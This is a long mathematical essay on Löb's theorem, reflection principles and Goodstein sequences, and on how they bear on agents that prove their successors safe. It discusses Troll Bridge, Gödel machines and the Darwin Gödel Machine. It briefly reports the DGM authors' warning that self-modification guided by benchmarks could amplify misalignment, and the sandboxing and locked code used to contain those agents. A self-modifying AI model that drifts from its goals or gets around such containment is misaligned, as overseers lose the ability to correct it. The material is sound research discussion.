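Without the quantifier, the corresponding rule, "from □A, infer A", adds no new theorems to PA. If PA proves □A, then □A is true, because PA proves only truths, and this means that PA already proves A. The rule is harmless even though PA can't prove □A → A in general.

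Weaver's two-case argument about proofs of 0 = 1 shows that quantified coherence would let a theory prove its own consistency, and the derivability conditions justify its steps. Let T be any consistent theory that contains PA and has a computable list of axioms, let □ stand for provability in T, and let A(g) be "g does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1". T proves A(g) → □A(g) by the reasoning behind condition 3. T also proves ¬A(g) → □(0 = 1), and since 0 = 1 implies A(g), conditions 1 and 2 give ¬A(g) → □A(g). So T proves that □A(g) holds for every g. Quantified coherence would then let T conclude that A(g) holds for every g, which is T's own consistency statement.

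The assumption of computable axioms matters because without it, a theory can prove every generalisation whose instances it proves. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is such a theory, since "for every n, A(n)" is true whenever each A(n) is true. But no machine could check its proofs, and no arithmetical formula defines provability in it.

T's proof that every A(g) is provable is not even partial evidence that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves the same thing. The logician Sergei Artemov, however, defends a more generous reading. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) studies selector proofs, in which a procedure takes any number x and returns a PA proof that x doesn't code a proof of a contradiction, and PA proves that the procedure always works. According to *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025), Artemov argues that this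 is the appropriate way to represent consistency in arithmetic, and that PA therefore proves its own consistency.

The disagreement is about what should be called "consistency", since nobody disputes which sentences PA proves. A selector proof isn't enough for a machine that needs the general statement before it may act.

Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA can't give a selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), and Löb's theorem shows why. A contradiction in that theory would amount to a PA proof of □(0 = 1). Suppose PA could prove that, for every x, PA proves "x does not code a proof of □(0 = 1)". If some x did code one, PA would prove that too, and would contradict itself. PA could therefore prove □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1). By Löb's theorem, with □(0 = 1) as A, PA would then prove □(0 = 1), which is false.

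### Goodstein sequences

The gap affects ordinary mathematics as well as statements about proofs, such as Weaver's A(g). One example involves Goodstein sequences. To build the sequence from 4, we write 4 in powers of 2, with the exponents in powers of 2 as well, so that 4 = 2². We replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1, which gives 3³ − 1 = 26. We then write 26 in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue with larger and larger bases. The sequence from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and Kirby and Paris (1982) mention in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic* that it reaches zero after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

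The digits show why it has to come down.

| Term | Base | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 41 | 4 | 2, 2, 1 |
| 60 | 5 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 83 | 6 | 2, 1, 5 |

The digits can be read like a date, with the year first, and this date moves backwards at every step. The terms grow because the base grows, but changing the base doesn't change the digits, and subtracting 1 always lowers the date. A date made of three whole numbers can't move backwards forever. Larger starting numbers have exponents that must be written out in the same way, and the dates become ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite. These ordinals are the ones below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, where ω is the first infinite ordinal. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends, using the fact that no sequence of ordinals descends forever.

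For any particular starting number, PA proves that the sequence ends, since a long enough calculation would show it. Kirby and Paris proved that PA can't prove the general statement that all the sequences end. They showed that induction restricted to formulas of complexity k covers all starting numbers below a tower of powers about k levels high, but not those in a tower one level higher. PA allows induction for formulas of every complexity, so it covers the starting numbers below any given tower, but a single proof uses only finitely many induction axioms and so can't cover all starting numbers.

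A single procedure produces these proofs for all starting numbers, and PA can verify that it works. So PA proves "for every m, it is provable that the sequence from m ends" but not "for every m, the sequence from m ends". This is a more serious failure of quantified coherence than Weaver's example, because the procedure gives a real reason in each case and doesn't depend on PA being inconsistent.

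In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each PA proof and described a procedure that would turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating the procedure would produce an endless descent of ordinals. PA can't prove that computable descents of this kind always end, because it could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, notes that Goodstein's original manuscript included an unprovability claim. Paul Bernays, who refereed it, objected that PA can't express a statement about arbitrary sequences, and Goodstein removed the claim. Rathjen argues that a version restricted to simply computable sequences could have been proved in the 1940s, decades before Kirby and Paris.

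### Reasoners who believe they are right

Löb's proof uses only the three conditions and the sentence L, so it also works for belief. *Logicians who reason about themselves* (Smullyan, 1986) made the comparison explicit by replacing the sentences a system proves with the propositions a logician believes. If BA means "she believes A", the conditions describe an idealised reasoner who believes everything she can prove, draws the consequences of her beliefs, and, whenever she believes something, believes that she believes it.

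Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* (1987) sets such problems on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Imagine a patient there who is convinced that if she believes she will recover, she will. An islander tells her, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, you will recover." She reasons, "Suppose I come to believe he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, and I will also believe that I believe he is a knight. So I will believe that I will recover, and therefore I will recover. So what he told me is true, and he is a knight." She now believes he is a knight, so she concludes, without any medical evidence, that she will recover.

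Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if she believes "if I believe p, then p" only when she already believes p. Löb's theorem implies that every reasoner who satisfies the conditions, and for whom sentences like L are available, is modest. Even mild self-approval can make such a reasoner inconsistent. Smullyan calls a reasoner stable if she believes p whenever she believes that she believes p. PA is stable in this sense. But if a stable reasoner believes that she is stable, she accepts BBp → Bp for every p. By Löb's theorem, she then believes Bp for every p. Because she is stable, she also believes every p, including contradictions.

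The standard logics of knowledge and belief don't describe modest reasoners. Logics of knowledge such as S4 and S5 have the axiom "if she knows A, then A" for every A, and this is line 7 of Löb's proof. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach shows that with L, these logics prove that the agent knows every sentence.

Self-reference also makes KD45, the usual logic of belief, inconsistent, even though KD45 allows false beliefs and requires only that the agent never believe a contradiction. Let A be a contradiction, so that L means "she does not believe this sentence". The first six lines of Löb's proof show that if she believes L, she believes a contradiction. KD45 rules that out, so she doesn't believe L. This is what L means, so the logic has proved L. By condition 1 she believes whatever the logic proves, so she believes L, which contradicts the earlier result that she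 doesn't.

At least one assumption must be dropped, and Ahrenbach drops the assumption that whenever the agent believes something, she believes that she believes it. One could also keep "if she knows A, then A" as a true description of the agent without requiring her to know it. Similarly, PA's soundness schema is true, but PA does not prove every instance of it.

Defenders of the standard logics can reply that their formal languages don't contain L and that the logics are consistent without it. Ahrenbach answers that people clearly do understand such sentences, and that game theorists already use a self-referential notion when they define common knowledge as "A, and everybody knows this sentence". The second point seems weak, since logicians have consistent versions of S5 with common knowledge, and that definition doesn't produce a sentence like L. The first is better, because if an agent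 can do arithmetic and has a predicate for its own beliefs that applies to the code numbers of sentences, the diagonal lemma produces L automatically. Perlis (1986) had made a related point in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*. Because of a negative result by Richard Montague, researchers had switched from predicates of sentences to modal operators like B, which seemed safer. Perlis showed that the operators are no safer once the language allows self-reference, though remedies exist for both.

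## Agents that act on proofs and build successors

Löb's theorem doesn't hinder Smullyan's modest reasoner, because she can wait for a proof of each statement before she believes it. A machine that has to decide today whether to switch on another machine can't wait for the proofs the second machine will find later. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built their 2013 model around that decision.

### An agent that needs a proof before it acts

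The agent in the model has a goal, a list of possible actions, and a formal theory T that contains PA and describes the agent's surroundings. It may take an action b only after proving Safe(b) in T, where Safe(b) is the statement that b will either achieve the goal or leave a harmless default in place. For example, a machine that operates canal gates might have the goal of getting a boat through and the default of leaving the water levels as they are. If it finds no proof that opening a gate is safe, it leaves the gate shut.

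Building a successor is also an action, so the agent has to prove that doing so is safe. Suppose the successor uses the same theory and rule and, for simplicity, takes at most one action. The obvious proof has four steps.

1. The successor's design ensures that it will take an action b only if □Safe(b), that is, only if T proves Safe(b).
2. For every action b, if □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
3. So any action the successor takes will achieve the goal or leave the default in place.
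4. If it takes no action, the default stays in place anyway, so building the successor is safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the design, and steps 3 and 4 follow easily. But step 2 is an instance of the soundness schema for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if □Safe(b), then Safe(b)" only for actions b that it already proves safe. To get step 2 for every action, T would have to prove that every action is safe, including opening all the gates at once, and the safety rule would then be unnecessary.

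So the agent can't approve an exact copy of itself this way, even though it knows exactly how the copy works. If staying switched on until tomorrow counts as an action, the agent has the same trouble approving that.

The proof does work if the successor uses a theory T₀ whose soundness schema T can prove. T then proves everything that T₀ proves, since it can verify that a T₀ proof exists and apply the schema. But T₀ can't prove everything that T proves, because it would then prove its own soundness schema and, by Löb's theorem, be inconsistent. So T₀ is strictly weaker. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a line of such agents therefore needs successively weaker theories. An agent that starts a few levels above the weakest theory in the sequence can have a few generations of successors before the line reaches that theory.

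Each step down also loses some mathematics. For example, if T is PA with the uniform version of PA's soundness schema added, it proves that every Goodstein sequence ends, but a successor that uses plain PA can't prove this. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid the loss, but the theories they used have odd features.

Requiring the agent to prove only that the successor's actions will be safe *if* the agent's own proofs are reliable doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent may act on a proof of "if T is sound, then Safe(b)". It then acts, in effect, on proofs in T plus the assumption that T is sound. A successor with the same rule will do so too, so the agent needs to know that this larger theory is sound. The larger theory can't prove its own soundness, just as T can't. The objection that the agent is asking for too much works better against agents that merely compare a successor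 with themselves, as the Gödel machine does.

### Trust without prediction

The difficulty would disappear if the agent could predict the successor's action. It could then look for its own proof that the action is safe, and would never need to infer Safe(b) from □Safe(b).

The Vingean principle excludes this solution. It requires that an agent can trust a successor without predicting its specific actions. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out how hard it is to predict what a mind smarter than one's own will do. The programmers of a strong chess engine can't predict its moves, or they could play as well as it does. They still expect it to win, because they know it searches for winning moves. In the formal model, the agent may therefore reason about the successor's actions only in general terms, as in "for every action b, the successor takes b only if...".

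One reason for the principle is that an agent that simulates its successor has to do all of the successor's thinking first, so it gains little by building one. Another is that the agent lacks information the successor will have, because the successor will respond to events that haven't happened yet. Abram Demski, who has worked on these problems for many years, makes a similar point in *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 project description. It is easy to trust someone whose every action one can anticipate, Demski writes, but such foresight isn't realistic, so results that depend on it don't count as solutions for Demski.

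### Permission to act on known proofs

Weaver's machine has trouble even when it only has to act by itself, because it sometimes learns □A (that A is provable) when it needs A. This happens when an assistant reports a proof of A, or when the machine finds a short proof that a very long proof of A exists. Letting □A license any action that A licenses solves both cases, and we can extend the rule to □□A and so on.

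The remedy fails when the machine proves "A or □A" without proving either part. For example, suppose the machine uses PA and may act once it has established that PA is consistent. Let A be Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. PA proves "A or □A", since an inconsistent theory proves everything. But PA doesn't prove A, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it doesn't prove □A, because □A is false and PA proves only truths. Adding more boxes doesn't help, for the same reason.

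Weaver thinks that such a disjunction should license the action, because A is true in the first case, and in the second case A is provable and therefore true. The example makes this less obvious. Every theory of this kind, even an inconsistent one, proves the corresponding disjunction about itself, so the proof is no evidence that the theory is consistent. Going from "provable" to "true" requires the theory to be sound, so a machine that acts on the disjunction relies on its theory's soundness without being able to assert it. Relying on soundness in this way does no harm when the theory is PA.

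Weaver also considers adding a truth predicate to the theory, so that the machine can express the informal argument. But such a predicate, if consistent, would cover only the original theory. The machine would then reason in the enlarged theory, and it still couldn't infer A from the existence of a proof of A that used the new predicate.

Delegating actions is harder than any of these cases. When an assistant reports a proof, the machine has to accept only one conclusion, and only after the assistant has reached it. A successor that acts independently doesn't submit its conclusions for approval, so its builder has to accept all of them in advance. Weaver suggests letting the second machine think but not act, which reduces delegation to the assistant case. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean barring changes to some parts of its code. That seems sensible where most of the work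 is thinking, but the protected parts can never improve.

### Troll Bridge

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to reject a safe action. Demski gives an example in the 2019 post *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay put. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge. The agent gets a utility of 10 if it crosses and the bridge holds, −10 if it crosses and the bridge explodes, and 0 if it stays. Since PA is consistent, crossing would give the agent 10.

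The agent looks for PA proofs of statements of the form "if the agent does this, the payoff is that" and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The following argument about the agent's program can be carried out in PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves B, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays 10 or a proof that crossing pays 0.
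3. PA can retrace the search that led the agent to cross, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA therefore proves that the payoff is −10, and also that it is 10 or 0. So PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

This proves □B → B in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves B. The agent finds the proof of B, compares −10 with the 0 it would get for staying, and stays.

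B is true because the agent doesn't cross, and a conditional with a false first part counts as true, so the agent hasn't proved anything false. Demski doesn't object to the refusal to cross, since an agent that can't prove PA consistent can't prove that the bridge will hold. But it is odd that the agent is certain the bridge *would* explode, when at most it should be unsure. It also reasons as if its own choice could make arithmetic inconsistent.

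A reader of the post replied that the agent's reasoning sounds sane in plain English. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It must then have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so it had better not cross. Demski grants that this isn't obviously pathological but compares the agent to a chess player who assumes that only a crazy player would make a certain move, and that the rest of her play would therefore be terrible. She may reject a good move on that assumption alone, when she should work out what the move leads to before deciding that it would be crazy. That seems a fair complaint about how the agent weighs options, though it leaves open what method should replace it.

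A second version of the problem uses credences. The agent has credence 0 in anything PA refutes, and it takes the action with the higher expected payoff unless its credence that it will cross is 0, in which case it crosses. This "chicken rule" stops an agent from dismissing an action because it has proved that it won't take it. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. A similar argument from Löb's theorem makes the agent certain that crossing leads to an explosion. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a point and success still earned it 10. According to Demski, an agent that learns from experience could cross safely for a long time and then stop on the day it found the proof, although the post omits the details of that case.

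### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a machine that rewrites its own program only after proving that the rewrite helps. One part of its initial program interacts with the environment by any ordinary method, and another part searches for proofs. The axioms for these proofs describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, and the utility to maximise, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

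The machine searches for a new program together with a proof of a "target theorem", which states that switching to that program at a certain time has higher utility than leaving the current one running. Once it has the proof, the machine switches to the new program, which may overwrite almost anything, including the proof searcher. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility. For example, if a new subroutine runs twice as fast as the old one and takes only a moment to install, it may be easy to prove that installing it is worthwhile.

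Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is globally optimal in one sense. By the target theorem, switching now is better than leaving the current program running, even though that program would continue the search and might find a better rewrite later.

This result assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the machine can't prove that assumption from those axioms. Consistency also isn't always enough. Suppose the axioms include the false statement that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, and the machine would earn a large reward for finding such a number. With an unlimited lifetime, the machine could prove that a program devoted to the search would eventually succeed, switch to that program, and search forever. If the machine has a fixed lifespan and a fully specified environment, consistency is sufficient, because a long enough calculation would refute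 any false target theorem. Otherwise, the designer has to make sure that the axioms are right about utility.

The machine can act on a target theorem without proving that its own theory is sound. Löb's theorem matters when the machine evaluates a new program that will also rewrite itself on the basis of proofs. To show that the new program will do well, the machine may have to show that the program's future proofs will lead to good rewrites.

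If the new program finds the same proofs as the old one, only faster, any bad rewrites would occur in both, so the machine can prefer the faster one without assuming that the proofs are sound. This comparison no longer works if the new program uses new axioms or searches differently. Schmidhuber correctly says that a proof of a target theorem also covers all the later modifications that the switch affects, but this makes such proofs hard to find when those modifications depend on unfamiliar kinds of proof.

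Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, and replies that humans couldn't do much about them either. But people often adopt better tools and methods without proving that they are better.

### Benchmarks in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the proofs with tests. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool might help a coding agent in one set-up and confuse it in another.

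The system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies records of its test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the modified agent on a coding benchmark. The modified agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

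The experiments ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. The table compares the starting agent with the best one found. It includes tests with other language models and on the benchmark that the search didn't use.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
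| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, after a search on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after a search on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the changes. There was also less progress without the archive, because one bad change made later improvements harder. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents, and a rule requiring improvement at every step would have rejected both.

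The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise here because no agent has to establish anything general about its successors, but the system also offers no guarantee about them. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a better coding score is better at modifying itself, and they warn that if the benchmarks miss properties such as safety, the process could amplify misalignment over the generations. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and monitored the changes. The agents also couldn't alter the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. Trust in the system therefore rested largely on people and on code that the agents couldn't rewrite, which is similar to Weaver's suggestion to put some parts off limits.

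Later versions loosen some of these restrictions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, next in the line according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), evaluates an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure's true value would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so a real system can only estimate it. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond coding and lets agents modify the procedure they use to propose improvements. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the series with "comparative evolution", a term from its title.

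### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

Researchers were arguing about whether the obstacle mattered in practice before any of these systems existed. In November 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in the post *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* that useful theoretical ideas often go undiscovered for no good reason. One of his examples was a recent result on probabilities that refer to themselves. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on machine learning, replied in the comments that MIRI had oversold that result and that the Löbian obstacle was a misguided choice of problem.

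Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own future behaviour well enough despite Löb's theorem, and saw no argument that AI systems should be different. Programmers also routinely prove facts about programs, although no general procedure can decide such facts for every program. Paul Christiano, whose result Muehlhauser had cited, replied that nobody had a formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He argued that if humans can reason this way, there is something interesting we don't yet understand. For programs that search for proofs, simple Gödelian arguments do rule out the kind of claim a self-modifying agent would want to prove.

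Steinhardt then proposed, more concretely, that a machine could choose only successors that are easy to analyse, for example by dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and checking every possible transition between them. Or it could demand a safety proof with each modification. Benja Fallenstein, who was working on the obstacle with MIRI, replied that the problem starts with the second rule. We approve of the rule because we think a modification with a safety proof will be safe, but the machine can't use the same reasoning about a successor that follows the rule.

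Fallenstein imagined a long series of machines in which each designs the next. Nobody can examine the millionth machine today, so any confidence in it has to come from a general argument that safe machines build safe machines. Fallenstein also imagined an exact computer emulation of Steinhardt that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself. Fallenstein expected that an emulation relying on ordinary human judgement would either make a fatal mistake or give up on most of the changes. Fallenstein knew of no method except formal proof that could give enough confidence. Steinhardt confirmed that this was roughly their main disagreement, and thought it likely that some safe method of reasoning closer to human thought would not be limited by Löb's theorem.

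Steinhardt and Fallenstein each seem to be right about part of this. Many useful modifications, such as replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one that gives the same results, don't raise the obstacle. It arises when a successor will reach conclusions that its builder can't check in advance, and Steinhardt's finite checks would restrict a machine to successors that it can analyse. The self-improving systems built since 2025 support Steinhardt's expectation that practical work would take a different approach. But they don't answer Fallenstein, because benchmark scores provide far less confidence than a billion successive changes would require.

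MIRI also tried to implement reflection in HOL, a program for checking formal proofs, according to a 2016 document published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. One aim was to find out whether putting the theory into working code would reveal new problems. The document describes progress as slow because HOL was unpolished in a number of ways.

Demski has since given up on the proof-based approach, writing in a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, "I have lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". A property tiles when agents that have it are content for their successors to have it too, and Demski still studies which properties do. Demski's reasons for the change were that results about probabilistic agents look strong enough, the solutions look less suspicious, and maximising expected value better describes what agents do. Demski would also rather prove safety properties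 of a whole system than have it prove that each action is safe, but still expects arguments like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would trust their successors, so Demski and colleagues sketch results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Probabilistic reasoning doesn't remove every difficulty that comes from Löb's theorem, though, since the second agent at the troll's bridge had credences and still refused to cross.

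## Adding trust in stages

A machine that can't prove its own theory sound could do so in a stronger theory. The oldest response to Gödel's theorem is to accept a theory T, add the statement that T is sound, and repeat the step with the enlarged theory. Turing pointed out in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) that Gödel's theorem provides a way to get from any system to a more complete one, and that the process can continue past infinitely many steps.

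### A ladder of theories

Let T+1 be T plus its soundness schema, so that T+1 proves "if T proves A, then A" for every sentence A. T+2 adds the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. T+ω combines the axioms of all the finite stages. If T is PA, T+1 proves that PA is consistent, T+2 proves that T+1 is consistent, and T+ω proves the consistency of each finite stage.

T+ω doesn't prove its own consistency. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so if T+ω proved its own consistency, some finite stage T+n would prove it too. Since T+ω includes T+n, T+n would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. We can continue with T+ω+1, which adds the soundness schema for T+ω, then T+ω+2, and eventually T+ω·2, which combines all of these.

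If T proves only truths, so does every theory on this ladder, because each step adds only true statements. It isn't enough for T to be consistent, because PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so adding its soundness schema produces a contradiction at the first step.

A line of successors that moves down this ladder from T+5 has at most five more generations. A machine that uses T+ω can build a successor that uses T+n for any finite n, whether 1,000 or 1,000,000, but the n it chooses limits how many generations can follow. Starting from T+ω·2 only adds a second such choice. Every line of successors that moves down the ladder ends, because no sequence of ordinals descends forever.

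### Turing's theorem

To write "provable in T+ω" in the language of arithmetic, we need a program that lists the axioms of T+ω. Different programs can produce the same list, and T may be unable to prove that they do. An ordinal notation is a code for an ordinal, and this code determines which programs to use. The theory at stage ω+1 therefore depends on the notation as well as the ordinal.

A Π₁ sentence states that every number passes some finite check. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. Turing proved that for every true Π₁ sentence there is a notation for ω+1 whose theory proves it, even if each stage adds only the claim that the one before is consistent.

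The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* points out that a simpler trick has the same effect. Suppose a program prints the axioms of PA one at a time, and after each one it tests the next even number, starting from 4. If it ever finds one that isn't the sum of two primes, it also prints 0 = 1 as an axiom. Call the theory it lists PA*. PA can prove that if Goldbach's conjecture is false, PA* is inconsistent. So if we add the statement that PA* is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture follows.

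If the conjecture is true, PA* has exactly the axioms of PA, and the added statement is just an unusual way of saying that PA is consistent. But to know that PA* is PA, we must already know that the conjecture is true. Turing's proof uses a similar trick in the program that lists the stages below ω. The theorem needs stage ω+1 only because no finite stage uses such a program, and the proof doesn't use the infinitely many consistency statements added along the way.

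### Feferman's theorem

Turing hoped that a stronger schema would also reach the true Π₂ sentences, which have the form "for every m there is an n that passes the check", such as "every Goodstein sequence ends". The ordinary soundness schema can't do this, however long we continue. Each instance of it has the form "if T proves A, then A". If T doesn't prove A, then "no number codes a proof of A" is a true Π₁ sentence, and the instance follows from it. If T proves A, the instance follows from A. So at every stage, each theorem follows from the starting theory and true Π₁ sentences. If we start from PA, these aren't enough to prove that every Goodstein sequence ends.

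In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman replaced the schema with uniform reflection, "for every n, if A(n) is provable, then A(n)". With this change, if the stages start from PA, every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof at some stage below ω^(ω^(ω+1)), given a suitable notation.

Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) give a much simpler proof in *Feferman's completeness theorem*. For any arithmetical sentence, they construct a computable ordering of numbers that has no infinite descending sequence exactly when the sentence is true. Adding uniform reflection repeatedly along this ordering, and once more at the end, yields a theory that proves induction along the ordering, and the sentence follows from that induction. One step of the proof uses Löb's theorem, which is usually the obstacle.

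They also find how many stages are needed. Π₃ sentences have the form "for every m there is an n such that every k passes the check", and each further switch between "every" and "some" raises the number by one. An ordering of length ωⁿ + 1 is enough for all true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentences, so ω + 1 is enough for Π₃. Length ωⁿ isn't enough even for all true Π₂ₙ sentences. With the kind of notations Turing and Feferman used, ωⁿ⁺¹ + 1 is an upper bound, so either way every arithmetical truth appears below ω^ω.

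The construction works for false sentences too, so we can't use it to discover all the truths of arithmetic. Given a sentence and its negation, it produces two theories, and each proves the sentence it was built from. One of the two theories is built along an ordering with an infinite descending sequence, and it proves something false. To tell which ordering has no such sequence, we need to know which sentence is true. That information enters through the choice of notation, and the added trust does not help us choose.

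Choosing all the notations in advance doesn't help either. Feferman showed that a single path through the notations can reach every arithmetical truth, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that no such path can be defined even by a Σ¹₁ formula, which can quantify over sets of numbers and so goes well beyond the language of arithmetic. Pakhomov and colleagues regard Feferman's theorem as a negative result, because it shows that the number of stages needed to prove a sentence doesn't measure the sentence's strength. With natural notations, which nobody has designed around a particular sentence, the number of stages is some guide to strength.

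### Only stages already proved safe

The logician Georg Kreisel proposed a restriction that prevents this. A reasoner may move to a stage only after proving, in a theory she already accepts, that the stage's notation is well-founded, meaning that it permits no infinite descent. Longer orderings then give her stronger theories, in which she may be able to prove that still longer orderings are well-founded.

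Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently found that the reasoner can reach every ordinal below one called Γ₀, but not Γ₀ itself. Γ₀ is far larger than ε₀, the bound on the ordinals in Gentzen's consistency proof. ε₀ is the first ordinal α for which ω^α = α. We can list all the ordinals with this property in increasing order, then make a second list of those that equal their own position in the first list, and continue making lists in this way. Let γ₁ be ε₀, let γ₂ be the first ordinal on list number γ₁, let γ₃ be the first on list number γ₂, and so on. Γ₀ is the limit of this sequence.

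Feferman and Kreisel were trying to describe predicative mathematics, which accepts the natural numbers but rules out defining a set by referring to a totality that contains it. Many logicians have since taken Γ₀ to be the exact limit of that standpoint.

In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* (2005), Weaver objects that a reasoner who can reach every stage below Γ₀ should be able to go further. The step from γₙ to γₙ₊₁ is essentially the same for every n. A reasoner who understands it once and accepts ordinary induction should conclude that every γₙ is well-founded, and therefore that Γ₀ is too. It is hard to see how an outsider could know that she would accept each step if she couldn't know it herself.

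The dispute is about two ways of stating a predicativist's trust. The first is a rule that once she has proved a notation well-founded, she may infer whatever the theory at that stage proves. The second is a general statement that for every notation, if it is well-founded, then everything the theory at that stage proves is true. The general statement takes her past Γ₀, which she can't reach with the rule alone. Kreisel objected that the general statement uses the concept of predicative proof, which isn't itself a predicative concept. Weaver replied that every use of the rule relies on the same concept, and that Kreisel's argument would also forbid a predicativist to accept modus ponens in general.

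Another of Kreisel's answers seems to be that the later proofs use sets that don't yet exist for the reasoner at the earlier stages, so she can't survey all the proofs at once. But she faces the same situation much earlier, when she has to reason about levels she hasn't yet built in order to accept all the finite levels of sets together. Without that step, she would never get to level ω.

Weaver also thinks the restricted process allows too much. A proof of well-foundedness that covers all sets doesn't obviously cover the property "everything this stage proves is true", because a predicativist can't assume that every property defines a set. Weaver proposes different predicative methods, which reach ordinals well beyond Γ₀.

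The objection that the reasoner should go further seems right about people. A formal theory can follow a rule of trust without proving the corresponding general statement, as PA does, and this is not a defect. But a person who has read and believes Feferman's analysis would need a reason to stop where it stops. If she goes further, Feferman's system no longer describes everything she accepts, and the same argument applies to any later system proposed as a complete description.

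### The implicit commitment thesis

Feferman saw reflection as a way to find out what else a person who accepts a theory ought to accept on the same grounds. In 2015, the philosopher Walter Dean called the underlying idea the implicit commitment thesis. The thesis is that anyone who accepts a theory T is thereby committed to statements that T doesn't prove, such as T's soundness. Dean argued that some coherent positions in the philosophy of mathematics contradict it.

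His main example is William Tait's finitist, who reasons about finite objects without assuming completed infinite collections. Tait held that the finitist can prove exactly what Primitive Recursive Arithmetic (PRA) proves. PRA is weaker than PA, and its functions are those computable with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start.

Uniform reflection would take the finitist beyond PRA. For any number m, logic alone proves that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then m has it. The proof goes from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on up to m. Uniform reflection turns "this is provable for each m" into "this is true for every m", which is the principle of induction. *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2018) explains that uniform reflection even for a weaker theory that the finitist accepts is equivalent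 to PA's full induction. Full induction supports functions such as Ackermann's, which grows too fast for PRA, so a finitist who accepted uniform reflection would have to give up finitism.

Dean called a theory epistemically stable if someone can have a coherent reason to accept it that doesn't oblige them to accept anything the theory can't prove. PA may be stable in this sense for a follower of Daniel Isaacson, who held that truths beyond PA, such as Goodstein's theorem, depend on hidden infinitary ideas. Nicolai and Piazza add the more extreme case of Edward Nelson, who doubted that 2ⁿ exists for every n. Adding uniform reflection for pure logic to a theory that meets Nelson's standards is enough to yield all of PA.

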